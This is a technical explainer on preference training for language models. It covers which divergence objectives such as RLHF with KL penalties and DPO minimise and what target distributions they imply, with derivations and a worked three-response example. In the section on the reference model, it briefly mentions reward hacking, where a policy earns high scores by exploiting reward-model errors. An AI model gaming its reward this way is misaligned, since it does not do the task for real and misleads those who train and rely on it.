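# Which divergence a preference objective minimizes and what target distribution it implies

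## Preferences, divergences and the places where a divergence enters training

In preference training, developers adjust a language model using judgments about which of two responses is better. It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique best known from the release of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three basic steps: train a model to follow instructions, collect human comparisons and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against the reward model. Current practice adds reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, but Lambert still treats preference training as a separate stage, concerned largely with style and with preferences that are hard to quantify.

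A language model assigns a probability to every possible response, and preference training changes those probabilities. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model being trained, called the *policy*, assigns to response y given prompt x. A training objective's *target distribution* is the distribution that would score best if the policy could represent any distribution. The target depends partly on a divergence, which is a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. How close the policy gets to the target can also depend on a divergence, though not necessarily the same one.

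### Comparisons and rewards

The raw material is a set of records, each with a prompt, the response an annotator preferred and the response the annotator rejected. Annotators disagree with one another, so a model of such data has to deal in probabilities. The standard choice is the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the *Bradley–Terry model* each response i has a positive strength s_i, and it beats response j with probability s_i/(s_i + s_j). Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, give this form alongside the one in everyday use, which replaces the strength with its logarithm, the reward r_i = log s_i:

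P(i beats j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The log-odds of preferring i to j then equal the difference of the two rewards. The same formula results if an annotator perceives each reward with Gumbel-distributed error and picks the response with the higher perceived reward.

If three responses to one prompt, A, B and C, have strengths 6, 3 and 1, people prefer A to B two times in three, B to C three times in four, and A to C six times in seven. The rewards are log 6 ≈ 1.79, log 3 ≈ 1.10 and log 1 = 0. Only differences between rewards matter, so strengths of 60, 30 and 10 would describe the same preferences, and the zero for C is chosen for convenience. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) also gives the Plackett–Luce model, which extends this model to rankings. It predicts that people who see all three responses at once put A first 60 percent of the time,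 B 30 percent and C 10 percent. Those shares are the obvious candidate for "the distribution of what people prefer" in this example.

The assumption behind all this is strong. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A must beat C at exactly 6 to 1. Raheja and Pochhi point out that real preferences can be circular, with A over B, B over C and C over A, when a different quality decides each comparison. They add that annotators differ in their tastes, and that pairwise comparisons alone cannot reveal how many kinds of annotator there are. In the three-response example, the human data fit the model perfectly, so anything that goes wrong comes from the training objective.

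Developers learn rewards from real comparisons by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the preferred ("winning") response and y_l the rejected ("losing") one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) and its descendants drop the separate reward model and replace r with an *implicit reward*, which is a function of the policy's own probability.

### The reference model and the penalty

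Given a reward, the simplest objective is to maximize its average. This works badly for a language model because, as *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring sequence. Better exploration would not help, because the optimum itself is degenerate. In the example, the policy would always answer A, although four in ten people would have put B or C first. Ties cause another problem, which Dymetman (2026) analyzes in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* for rewards that only mark an answer as right or wrong. A policy that always repeats one correct answer earns the same average reward as one that spreads its probability over all the correct answers.

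The usual remedy brings in a second model. The *reference model*, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model as it stood before preference training, typically just after supervised fine-tuning. The objective becomes

maximize E_π[r(x, y)] − β D(π, π_ref),

where D is a divergence and β sets the strength of the penalty. Raheja and Pochhi give three purposes for it: it limits reward hacking, in which the policy earns high scores by exploiting errors in the reward model, it preserves variety in the responses, and it makes the optimization problem well-posed. Not everyone keeps the penalty. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, note that some work on reasoning models sets β to zero and optimizes the bare reward.

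The most common D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference, KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[log(π/π_ref)]. Suppose the reference in the example is uniform, with probability one third for each response. The reference policy itself has an average reward of 0.96 and zero divergence. Always answering A gives an average reward of 1.79 and a divergence of log 3 ≈ 1.10. A policy with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gives an average reward of 1.40 and a divergence of 0.20. With β = 1, the net scores (reward minus β times divergence) are 0.96, 0.69 and 1.20, so the third policy is the best of the three. With β = 0.1, they are 0.96, 1.68 and 1.38, so always answering A is best. Only β differs between the two cases; the human preferences and the choice of divergence are the same.

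### A family of divergences

KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p) are different quantities. *Reverse KL* means KL(policy‖other) and *forward KL* means KL(other‖policy), but both terms are ambiguous until "other" is specified as the reference model or the target. Wang and colleagues use "reverse KL" for the divergence of the policy from the reference, while Lambert uses it for the divergence of the policy from the target when explaining why reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised training. The direction can matter a great deal. For the policy that always answers A, the reverse KL to the uniform reference is 1.10 and the forward KL is infinite, because the reference gives B and C some probability and the policy gives them none.

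Both belong to a larger class. An *f-divergence* between distributions p and q has the form

D_f(p, q) = E_q[f(p/q)],

with f convex and f(1) = 0. Here p is the policy and q the reference, and u = π/π_ref is the factor by which training has raised or lowered the probability of a response. The functions below follow Wang and colleagues.

| Divergence | f(u) | f′(u) | Slope at u = 0.1 | Slope at u = 10 |
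|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | u log u | log u + 1 | −2.30 | 2.30 |
| Forward KL | −log u | −1/u | −9.00 | 0.90 |
| Jensen–Shannon | u log u − (u+1) log((u+1)/2) | log(2u/(1+u)) | −1.70 | 0.60 |
| Chi-squared | (u−1)² | 2(u−1) | −1.80 | 18.00 |
| α-divergence | (u^(1−α) − (1−α)u − α)/(α(α−1)) | (1−u^(−α))/α | −4.32 (α = ½) | 1.37 (α = ½) |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence in this form is the sum of the KL divergences of the two distributions from their average. Many textbooks halve it.

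The derivative f′ matters more than f because it gives the rate at which the penalty changes as a response gains a little probability. Probability given to one response has to come from another, so only differences in f′ between responses matter. Adding a constant to f′ doesn't change these differences, so the last two columns shift each f′ to equal zero at u = 1. Under forward KL, the slope is much steeper for a response that has fallen to a tenth of its reference probability (−9) than for one that has risen tenfold (0.9). The slope is steeper for the response that has risen under chi-squared, while the two slopes are equal in size under reverse KL.

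The α-family interpolates between these cases. As α goes to 0, f′ tends to log u, which gives reverse KL. At α = 1, f′ is 1 − 1/u, which gives forward KL, and α = ½ gives a multiple of the squared Hellinger distance. Wang and colleagues define the family for α between 0 and 1, but f stays convex outside that range, and α = −1 gives half the chi-squared divergence.

Authors number the same divergences differently. The convention here is that of f-DPO, Wang and colleagues' extension of DPO to other penalties toward the reference. Kruszewski and colleagues in effect use α′ = 1 − α, which puts reverse KL at 1 and forward KL at 0. Shun-ichi Amari's original labels, which *AMiD* (2025) reproduces, put the two KL divergences at plus and minus 1. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses a Tsallis divergence as the penalty toward the reference, with KL at order 1 and chi-squared at order 2.

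| Label | Reverse KL | Forward KL | α in the f-DPO convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| f-DPO, α | 0 | 1 | α |
| Other common label, α′ | 1 | 0 | 1 − α′ |
| Amari, α_A | 1 | −1 | (1 − α_A)/2 |
| Tsallis, order k | 1 | none (zero at k = 0) | 1 − k |

These conversions assume that the policy comes first in the divergence. Exchanging the two distributions also turns α into 1 − α, so readers need to check the argument order as well as the label. The Tsallis version is also k times the α-divergence, so a Tsallis penalty of strength β matches an α-penalty of strength kβ. The same reported β can therefore correspond to different penalty strengths in different papers.

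### One Gaussian and two peaks

The textbook illustration of how the KL directions differ fits a single Gaussian to a target with two separated peaks. The target is an equal mixture of two Gaussians centred at −3 and +3, each with a standard deviation of 1. Only the centre and width of the single Gaussian can be adjusted.

Minimizing the reverse KL, KL(Gaussian‖target), fits the Gaussian to one peak, for example with centre 3 and standard deviation 1. Reverse KL averages over the Gaussian's own samples, so the missing peak at −3 barely affects it. The remaining divergence is log 2 ≈ 0.69, because the Gaussian is about twice as high as the target wherever the Gaussian has appreciable mass. Concentrating on some of the target's high-probability regions in this way is called *mode-seeking* behavior.

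Minimizing the forward KL, KL(target‖Gaussian), gives a centre of 0 and a standard deviation of about 3.16. Forward KL averages over the target's samples, half of which lie near −3, so a Gaussian with almost no probability there would have a high forward KL. The result is *mass-covering*, meaning that it puts probability everywhere the target has some. It also reaches its highest point at zero, in the gap between the target's peaks, where its density is almost thirty times the target's. The narrow curve is slightly better than the broad one on reverse KL (0.69 against 0.94) but much worse on forward KL (8.3 against 0.46).

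Divergences between the two KLs give intermediate fits. Li and Turner (2016) explain in *Rényi Divergence Variational Inference* that, for Gaussians and related families, minimizing an α-divergence means matching the moments of a blend of the target and the approximation. At forward KL the blend is the target itself, which here has mean 0 and variance 10, so the fitted standard deviation is √10 ≈ 3.16. *Alpha Entropy Search for New Information-based Bayesian Optimization* (2024), which assigns the two KLs the same α values as f-DPO, fits a Gaussian to a target with a narrow second peak. The fit covers more of that peak as α rises from 0 to 1.

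All of this depends on a single Gaussian being unable to match both peaks. With a mixture of two Gaussians, both KL divergences reach their minimum of zero at the target itself. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) uses the phrase "capacity mismatch" in the caption of its version of the figure. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) compares the restricted and unrestricted cases. A two-parameter Gaussian gives the familiar contrast between the two KL divergences. With a flexible categorical distribution, which has a separate probability for every outcome, minimizing either KL globally can approximate a complicated target well. Researchers dispute whether a language model is more like the Gaussian or the categorical distribution in this respect.

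### Two jobs for a divergence

In the illustration, the Gaussian moves toward the distribution that the divergence compares it with. In preference training, the policy usually starts at the reference model and moves away from it toward higher reward, while the divergence penalty discourages it from moving far. Wang and colleagues nevertheless attribute the low diversity of trained models to KL(policy‖reference) being mode-seeking, and Raheja and Pochhi likewise describe the choice of penalty as a trade-off between mode-seeking and mode-covering behavior. These accounts may be right about training, but the Gaussian illustration does not establish them.

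Preference training involves two divergences. The *regularizing divergence*, the D in the penalized objective, holds the policy close to the reference model. Together with the reward, the reference and β, it determines the target distribution. The *fitting divergence* measures the distance between the policy and that target, which training is meant to reduce. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*. They classify alignment methods by how each constructs its target and how each approximates it, and they criticize earlier work for largely failing to separate the two.

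Training that lowers either the regularizing divergence or the fitting divergence can raise the other, as the three-response example shows. Suppose the target is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A policy that still equals the uniform reference has a regularizing divergence of zero, whatever the choice of f, and a reverse KL to the target of 0.24. A policy that has reached the target has a fitting divergence of zero and a reverse KL to the reference of 0.20.

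If the policy can take any three probabilities, all the fitting divergences in the table have their minimum at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If B and C must have equal probability, the policy family is *misspecified*, meaning that it does not contain the target, and the minimum can depend on the divergence. Minimizing the forward KL to the target gives 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, while minimizing the reverse KL gives A slightly more, at about 0.63, 0.18 and 0.18. Go and colleagues note that even when the family contains the target, divergences with the same minimum can differ in how easily gradient descent finds it.

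The target distribution and the divergence being minimized are easy to conflate because, in the most common set-up, one choice determines both. Maximizing reward with a reverse KL penalty toward the reference is equivalent to minimizing the reverse KL from the policy to a target, an exponentially reweighted copy of the reference. The ICLR version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* accordingly describes the regularizer as determining both the target's shape and the divergence that training implicitly minimizes. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that this equivalence does not extend to forward KL. For arbitrary rewards, the gradient of a reward objective with a forward KL penalty is not the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target.

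Experiments that vary "the divergence" may therefore change either the regularizing divergence or the fitting divergence. In f-DPO, Wang and colleagues change the regularizing divergence, which changes the target. Go and colleagues can hold a target fixed and change only the fitting divergence. Kruszewski and colleagues also do this when training a model to write machine-checked proofs. Their target is the original model with its incorrect answers filtered out, and α controls only how the policy approaches that target.

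## The log reward and its exponentially weighted target

In the three-response example with a uniform reference and β = 1, the policy with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 scored better than two alternatives. A short calculation shows that it is the best possible policy.

### Deriving the target

Fix a prompt and leave it out of the notation. The objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

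and the probabilities π(y) have to sum to 1. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalizing model outputs, handles that constraint with a Lagrange multiplier: add λ(Σ π(y) − 1) to the objective, then set the derivative with respect to each probability to zero. This gives

r(y) − β[log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1] + λ = 0.

Solving for π(y) gives π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) times a factor that is the same for every response. The sum-to-one constraint fixes the factor, so the optimum is

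π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

The optimum is unique because J is strictly concave. Physicists call this form a Gibbs or Boltzmann distribution, and Z its partition function. Every response with nonzero probability under the reference also has nonzero probability under the target, however low its reward.

The logarithm in the derivative comes from the reverse KL penalty; another penalty would put a different function there.

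### The objective as a distance to the target

Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

Now substitute this for r in the objective. The reference model cancels:

J(π) = E_π[β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z − β log(π/π_ref)]
= β log Z − β E_π[log(π/π*)]
= β[log Z − KL(π‖π*)].

Only the last term depends on the policy, so raising J means lowering the reverse KL from the policy to the target. This holds for every policy, including one from a family that does not contain π*.

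The earlier scores can be used to check this result. With a uniform reference and β = 1, Z is 10/3 and log Z is 1.20. The reverse KL to the target is 0.24 for the uniform policy, 0.51 for always answering A, and zero for the target itself. Subtracting each divergence from 1.20 gives the same net scores of 0.96, 0.69 and 1.20.

Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, proved the identity for language models. They note that an influential 2019 paper on fine-tuning from human preferences, by Daniel Ziegler and colleagues, had mentioned the optimal policy without deriving it. The mathematics predates both papers. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, studied systems with "free" dynamics, meaning how they move without control. A controller's total cost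 is the KL divergence of the controlled trajectories from the free ones, plus any costs assigned to the states. The best controller follows the free dynamics reweighted by the exponential of minus the state costs, and its total cost is −log Z. Kappen and colleagues took this class of problems from Emanuel Todorov's 2007 work. Replacing the free dynamics with the reference model and the state cost with −r/β gives the target above.

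To optimize J, reinforcement learning code usually subtracts β log(π/π_ref) from the reward of each sampled response and maximizes the average. This modified reward depends on the policy, which would normally add a term to the gradient. Korbak and colleagues show that the extra term averages to zero because the policy's probabilities always sum to 1, so the ordinary policy-gradient method still works.

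For a real language model, Z is a sum over all possible responses, and computing the divergence from π* directly is impractical. But Z is the same for every policy. The difference between two policies' values of J, divided by β, is exactly the difference in their reverse KL to the target. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses reward minus the KL penalty to compare training methods for this reason. (Its β multiplies the reward, so a large β there means a weak penalty.)

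### Odds and the role of β

Z also drops out of the ratio of two responses' probabilities. GX-Chen and colleagues build much of their analysis on the resulting formula:

log(π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β.

The target's log-odds are the reference's log-odds plus the reward gap divided by β. Since the reward gap is the Bradley–Terry log-odds of human preference, the target odds are the human odds raised to the power 1/β, multiplied by the reference odds. With a uniform reference, a 2-to-1 preference for A over B stays at 2 to 1 when β is 1, becomes 4 to 1 when β is 0.5, and becomes 1,024 to 1 when β is 0.1.

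The table gives the targets for A, B and C, first with the uniform reference and then with a reference that strongly favors C.

| β | Target, uniform reference | Target, reference of 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.47, 0.33, 0.19 | 0.18, 0.38, 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.29, 0.43, 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.78, 0.20, 0.02 | 0.52, 0.39, 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.999, 0.001, 0.000 | 0.997, 0.003, 0.000 |

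Of these eight targets, only the one with the uniform reference and β = 1 matches the shares of people who would put each response first. With the second reference and β = 1, A and C are equally likely because the reference favors C by 6 to 1, which cancels people's 6 to 1 preference for A. B is the most likely response under this target, even though people prefer A to B two times in three.

Lowering β eventually puts A first. Two responses tie when their reward gap equals β times the gap between their log-probabilities under the reference. For A and B, that happens at β = log 2/log 3 ≈ 0.63. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore describe β as a knob for choosing between responses with higher rewards and responses that are already more likely under the reference model.

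The target is very sensitive to β when β is small. GX-Chen and colleagues consider two responses that are equally likely under the reference and differ in reward by 0.1. With β = 0.001, which they call a commonly used value, they find that the target makes the better response more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, however, since doubling both β and the rewards leaves the target unchanged.

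When two responses have the same reward, the second term of the formula is zero, so their ratio under the target equals their ratio under the reference for any β. Dymetman gives an example with five responses, where the first three are correct and have the same reward. The reference assigns these three responses probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. Lowering β moves probability from the incorrect responses to the correct ones, whose probabilities rise toward 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. The rarest correct response can therefore become up to twice as likely, but it stays just as rare relative to the other two.

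At low β, the objective also becomes nearly flat among policies that are always correct. Always giving the rarest correct response has a reverse KL to the target that is 1.61 higher than that of the 0.20, 0.44, 0.36 policy, but at β = 0.001 this lowers J by only 0.0016. This matters for explanations of mode collapse because the target may include several correct responses while the reward objective provides almost no incentive to keep them.

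### The reference model as a prior

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* treats the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and the target as the posterior. Training the policy then amounts to variational inference, which approximates a posterior by minimizing the reverse KL to it.

We can illustrate this reading with a filtering procedure. Subtracting log 6 from every reward in the example leaves the target unchanged and makes exp(r) equal to 1 for A, 1/2 for B and 1/6 for C. If we draw responses from the reference model and keep each one with probability exp(r), the remaining A, B and C responses are in the proportions 6 to 3 to 1 for the uniform reference and 2 to 3 to 2 for the second reference. Setting β to 0.5 squares the probabilities of keeping each response, as though every response had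 to pass the same test twice, and setting it to 0.1 is like requiring ten passes. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the extremes in similar terms, saying that training with no penalty treats the observation as "absolute truth", while a strong penalty makes the update modest.

Sometimes this is ordinary conditioning. If the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, and β is 1, the target is exactly the reference model's distribution given that the text is inoffensive. Rewards from human comparisons have no such direct meaning. The survival probability of 1/2 for B is the odds of people preferring B to A, used as if it were a probability. And setting β = 0.1 amounts to counting the same judgments ten times in the "posterior". *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) more cautiously calls the exponential a pseudo-likelihood and the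 operation a generalized Bayes update.

The same exponential appears in the literature on control as inference. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, sets the probability that an action is "optimal" equal to the exponential of its reward. He concedes that this choice may look arbitrary at first, but defends it because it yields a distribution in which worse trajectories are exponentially less likely.

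O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, object that such a posterior generally bears little relation to the probability that an action is best. In their example, one action has a certain reward of 1, a second has a reward of 2 or −2 with equal probability, and many others have rewards slightly below 1. The second action has an even chance of being best and the many others have none, yet exponentiating the expected rewards gives most of the probability to those others.

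Their main concern is exploration in unknown environments, and the objection doesn't change the algebra above, but it limits what one can conclude from a trained model's probabilities. A reward estimated from three comparisons shifts the target exactly as much as an equal reward estimated from three thousand, so a response's high probability under π* does not measure confidence that people prefer it.

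Training may not reach the target exactly. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* points out that widely used algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) only approximate the penalized objective. *Conditioning Predictive Models* adds that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the policy has moved a set distance from the reference. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* acknowledges that the Bayesian account helps little in choosing settings such as β. The account also doesn't explain why, in one set of RLHF experiments, the average reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the reference. Both issues concern the path of training, which a formula for the optimum doesn't describe.

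### From the target to the DPO loss

So far the reward has come first and the policy second. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, reverse the order. If every reward has an optimal policy, then every policy that gives each response some probability is optimal for some reward. Restoring the prompt x to the notation, that reward is

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

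The first term is DPO's implicit reward. It is a *log reward* because it depends on the logarithm of the policy's probability for the response. The second term contains the intractable sum, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the reward difference that the Bradley–Terry model uses to compare two responses to the same prompt.

What remains is a prediction of human choices from the policy's own probabilities. Fitting it to the data by maximum likelihood gives the DPO loss, the average over the comparisons of

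−log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))).

Developers can minimize this loss like that of any classifier, without sampling from the policy during training.

Dropping the constant loses no generality. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy. If the reference gives every response nonzero probability, each group of equivalent rewards contains exactly one of the form β log(π/π_ref). In the example with a uniform reference and β = 1, the implicit rewards of the target are 0.59, −0.11 and −1.20. Each is log Z ≈ 1.20 below the original reward, so the gaps between rewards are unchanged.

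At β = 0.5, the target gives A four times the probability of B. The difference in implicit reward is half of log 4, or log 2, so the model predicts that people choose A two times in three, which is the true rate. A model trained with DPO can thus predict human choices perfectly and still answer in different proportions, since β determines how reward differences translate into probability ratios. Rafailov and colleagues use β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization. At the default, a policy that exactly fits a 2-to-1 preference multiplies the reference odds by 1,024.

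Training settles at this point because the average gradient there is zero. Each comparison pushes up the log-probability of the preferred response and pushes down that of the rejected one, weighted by β times the probability the model gave to the opposite choice. At the target, two thirds of the comparisons between A and B favor A, each with weight β/3, and the remaining third favor B, each with weight 2β/3, so the pushes cancel. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weighting, the model could degenerate.

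DPO and PPO-based RLHF have the same target for the same reward, reference and β, but the policies they train may not end up equally close to it. Rafailov and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2-large, a small model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. Over 22 training runs with various methods and settings, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence from the reference, even when PPO had access to the true reward. By the identity for J, a policy with more reward at the same divergence is closer to the target in reverse KL, for any β. This result does not show which divergence the DPO loss itself minimizes.

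## Power rewards and the targets they imply

A developer can keep the rewards, the reference and β but replace the reverse KL penalty with another f-divergence. The objective is then

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π_ref(y) f(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

and its optimum is a different distribution.

### The target for any f-divergence

The Lagrange-multiplier derivation used for reverse KL works here too. The reference probability outside f cancels the one inside and, with the sign of λ reversed for convenience, every response with nonzero probability satisfies

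r(y) − β f′(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − λ = 0.

A strictly convex f has an increasing derivative, so f′ has an inverse, and

π*(y) = π_ref(y) (f′)^(−1)((r(y) − λ)/β).

For each prompt, λ is the single number that makes the probabilities of all responses sum to 1. *f-Divergence constrained policy improvement* (Belousov and Peters, 2018) derives policy updates for this class of penalties in general reinforcement learning, and *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) states the formula for language models.

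If f′(1) = 0, λ is the reward at which a response keeps its reference probability. Responses with higher rewards gain probability, and those with lower rewards lose it. Adding 5 to every reward raises λ by 5 and leaves the target unchanged. Two responses with equal rewards keep their reference odds under every f-divergence, because the formula multiplies both reference probabilities by the same factor. Finding λ usually takes a numerical search, which is easy for three responses but impractical for all the responses a language model could give.

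In their paper on f-DPO, Wang and colleagues first write the target differently, as π_ref (f′)^(−1)(r/β) divided by a normalizing constant Z. The two versions agree for reverse KL, because subtracting λ inside an exponential is the same as dividing by a constant outside it. No other function has this property, so the version with Z is exact only for reverse KL. It fails for forward KL, where f′(u) = −1/u and the inverse turns A's reward of 1.79 into −0.56 and B's reward of 1.10 into −0.91. Dividing both by a negative Z makes them positive but gives B more probability than A, even though B has the lower reward. The mistake does not affect f-DPO itself, because Wang and colleagues later give the version with λ and build their loss on that.

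Hsu and colleagues use the same shortcut when they write the chi-squared solution as the reference probability times the reward divided by the penalty strength, up to normalization. With rewards between 0 and 1, the penalty strength cancels out, so this expression can't be the exact optimum at every strength. Zhu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *q-Exponential Family For Policy Optimization*, warn that the outside and inside normalizers do not correspond in the usual way when a generalized exponential replaces the ordinary one.

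### The power-law target

For the α-divergence, f′(u) = (1 − u^(−α))/α. Setting this equal to (r − λ)/β and solving for u gives

π*(y)/π_ref(y) = [1 − α(r(y) − λ)/β]^(−1/α).

This function is a *q-exponential* with index q = 1 + α, a generalization of the exponential function that comes from statistical physics. As α goes to 0, it becomes exp((r − λ)/β), the earlier result.

At α = 1, the penalty is the forward KL from the reference to the policy, KL(π_ref‖π), and the target is

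π*(y) = β π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ = λ + β.

GX-Chen and colleagues derive this form and note that Λ must exceed the highest reward. Multiplying both sides by Λ − r(y) and summing over responses shows that λ is the average reward under the target. Forward KL averages over the reference model's responses, so it does not directly penalize probability on responses that the reference never gives. If such a response has the highest reward, the optimum can give it some probability, whereas reverse KL would rule it out.

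At α = −1, the penalty is half the chi-squared divergence and the target is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) [1 + (r(y) − λ)/β]₊,

where the subscript means that negative values become zero. The weight on each response is now a straight line in its reward. If no response falls to zero, λ is the average reward under the reference model.

These shapes follow from how steeply each penalty increases as a response becomes more or less likely than under the reference. With forward KL, a response becomes a hundred times as likely when its reward is 0.99β above λ, and a hundredth as likely when its reward is 99β below λ. With the chi-squared penalty, the distances are swapped, to 99β above and 0.99β below. With reverse KL, both distances are 4.6β.

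The table gives the targets for A, B and C in the running example, with the uniform reference and rewards of 1.79, 1.10 and 0.

| β | α = 1 (forward KL) | α = ½ | α = 0 (reverse KL) | α = −1 (chi-squared type) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.593, 0.266, 0.142 | 0.598, 0.279, 0.124 | 0.600, 0.300, 0.100 | 0.609, 0.378, 0.012 |
| 0.5 | 0.736, 0.181, 0.083 | 0.763, 0.182, 0.055 | 0.783, 0.196, 0.022 | 0.731, 0.269, 0 |
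| 0.1 | 0.936, 0.046, 0.018 | 0.976, 0.020, 0.004 | 0.999, 0.001, 0.000 | 1, 0, 0 |

At β = 1, the probability of A stays between 0.593 and 0.609 across the penalties, while that of C varies almost twelvefold, from 0.012 to 0.142. At β = 0.5, the probability of C ranges from 0 to 0.083. The probability of A varies by about five percentage points and is highest under reverse KL, which is in the middle of the family.

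The result changes when the best response is rare under the reference. With the second reference from the previous section, which gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60, the targets at β = 1 are 0.39, 0.32 and 0.29 for forward KL, 0.29, 0.43 and 0.29 for reverse KL, and 0.23, 0.48 and 0.29 for α = −1. C's probability is nearly the same in all three targets, but the most likely response is A under forward KL and B under the other two penalties. This is because forward KL penalizes a large increase from A's reference probability of 0.10 the least.

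As β falls, all these targets move toward always giving A, but at different speeds. For small β, the forward KL target gives each inferior response a probability of about β π_ref(y)/(r_max − r(y)), where r_max is the highest reward, so this probability is proportional to β. For α between 0 and 1, it is proportional to β^(1/α), and for reverse KL it shrinks exponentially in 1/β.

| Probability of not giving A | α = 1 | α = ½ | α = 0 | α = −1 |
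|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.024 | 0.001 | 0 |
| β = 0.01 | 0.0066 | 0.0003 | 8 × 10^(−31) | 0 |

With a forward KL penalty at β = 0.01, B and C still have a combined probability of about 1 in 150, whereas under reverse KL they would practically never be sampled.

### Responses with zero probability

The zeros in the last column come from a constraint that the derivation has so far ignored, namely that probabilities can't be negative. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which extend Lagrange multipliers to inequalities, handle it with an extra term μ(y) for each response:

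r(y) − β f′(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − λ + μ(y) = 0, with μ(y) ≥ 0 and μ(y) π(y) = 0.

The last condition means that μ(y) can be nonzero only for a response with zero probability. Whether any such response exists depends on f′ near zero. Under reverse KL, f′ goes to minus infinity there, so adding probability to an excluded response initially lowers the penalty at an infinite rate, and no reward is low enough to justify excluding it. For α = −1, f′(0) is −1, and the optimum drops every response whose reward is at or below λ − β. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) gives the general rule that a response can drop out only if f′ has a finite limit at zero, and does so when (r − λ)/β is at or below that limit.

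In the running example, C drops out once β falls to 0.96, and B follows at 0.23. Below that, the target always gives A.

DPO-style training infers the reward from the policy, which fails where the policy's probability is zero. At β = 0.5 and α = −1, λ is about 1.20, so C gets zero probability whether its reward is 0.69, 0 or −10. Inferring C's reward from the target policy as if μ were zero gives 0.70, which implies that people prefer A to C at odds of 3 to 1, when the true odds are 6 to 1.

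Wang and colleagues therefore require that f′ be undefined at zero and that the reference give every response some probability. Then μ(y) is zero everywhere, and the reward is β f′(π/π_ref) plus a constant that cancels in comparisons. The condition on f′ excludes total variation, chi-squared, and members of the α-family with negative α, for which f′(0) = 1/α is finite. Values of α above 1 would satisfy it, but they lie outside the range that Wang and colleagues use. Chi-squared preference optimization satisfies it by adding a reverse KL term to the chi-squared divergence.

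Outside preference training, researchers sometimes want some probabilities to be exactly zero. With a uniform reference over three responses, the α = −1 target is the point on the probability simplex closest in Euclidean distance to the rewards divided by 3β. At β = 1, the divided rewards are 0.597, 0.366 and 0, and adding 0.012 to each gives the target in the table. This projection is called *sparsemax*, and in reinforcement learning it results from replacing the usual entropy bonus with one based on Tsallis entropy. Zhu, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) explain in *General Munchausen Reinforcement Learning with Tsallis Kullback-Leibler Divergence* that sparsemax is appealing because it keeps the policy random, but only among the more promising actions.

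Zhu and colleagues also report that the Tsallis entropy bonus alone often did worse than existing methods. Penalizing Tsallis divergence from the previous policy worked better. At order 2, the chi-squared case, it improved significantly on ordinary KL across 35 Atari games. These penalties keep each policy close to the previous one, so the result is little evidence about penalties toward a fixed reference model. The threshold that corresponds to λ has a closed form only at orders 1, 2 and infinity, and they approximate it at other orders.

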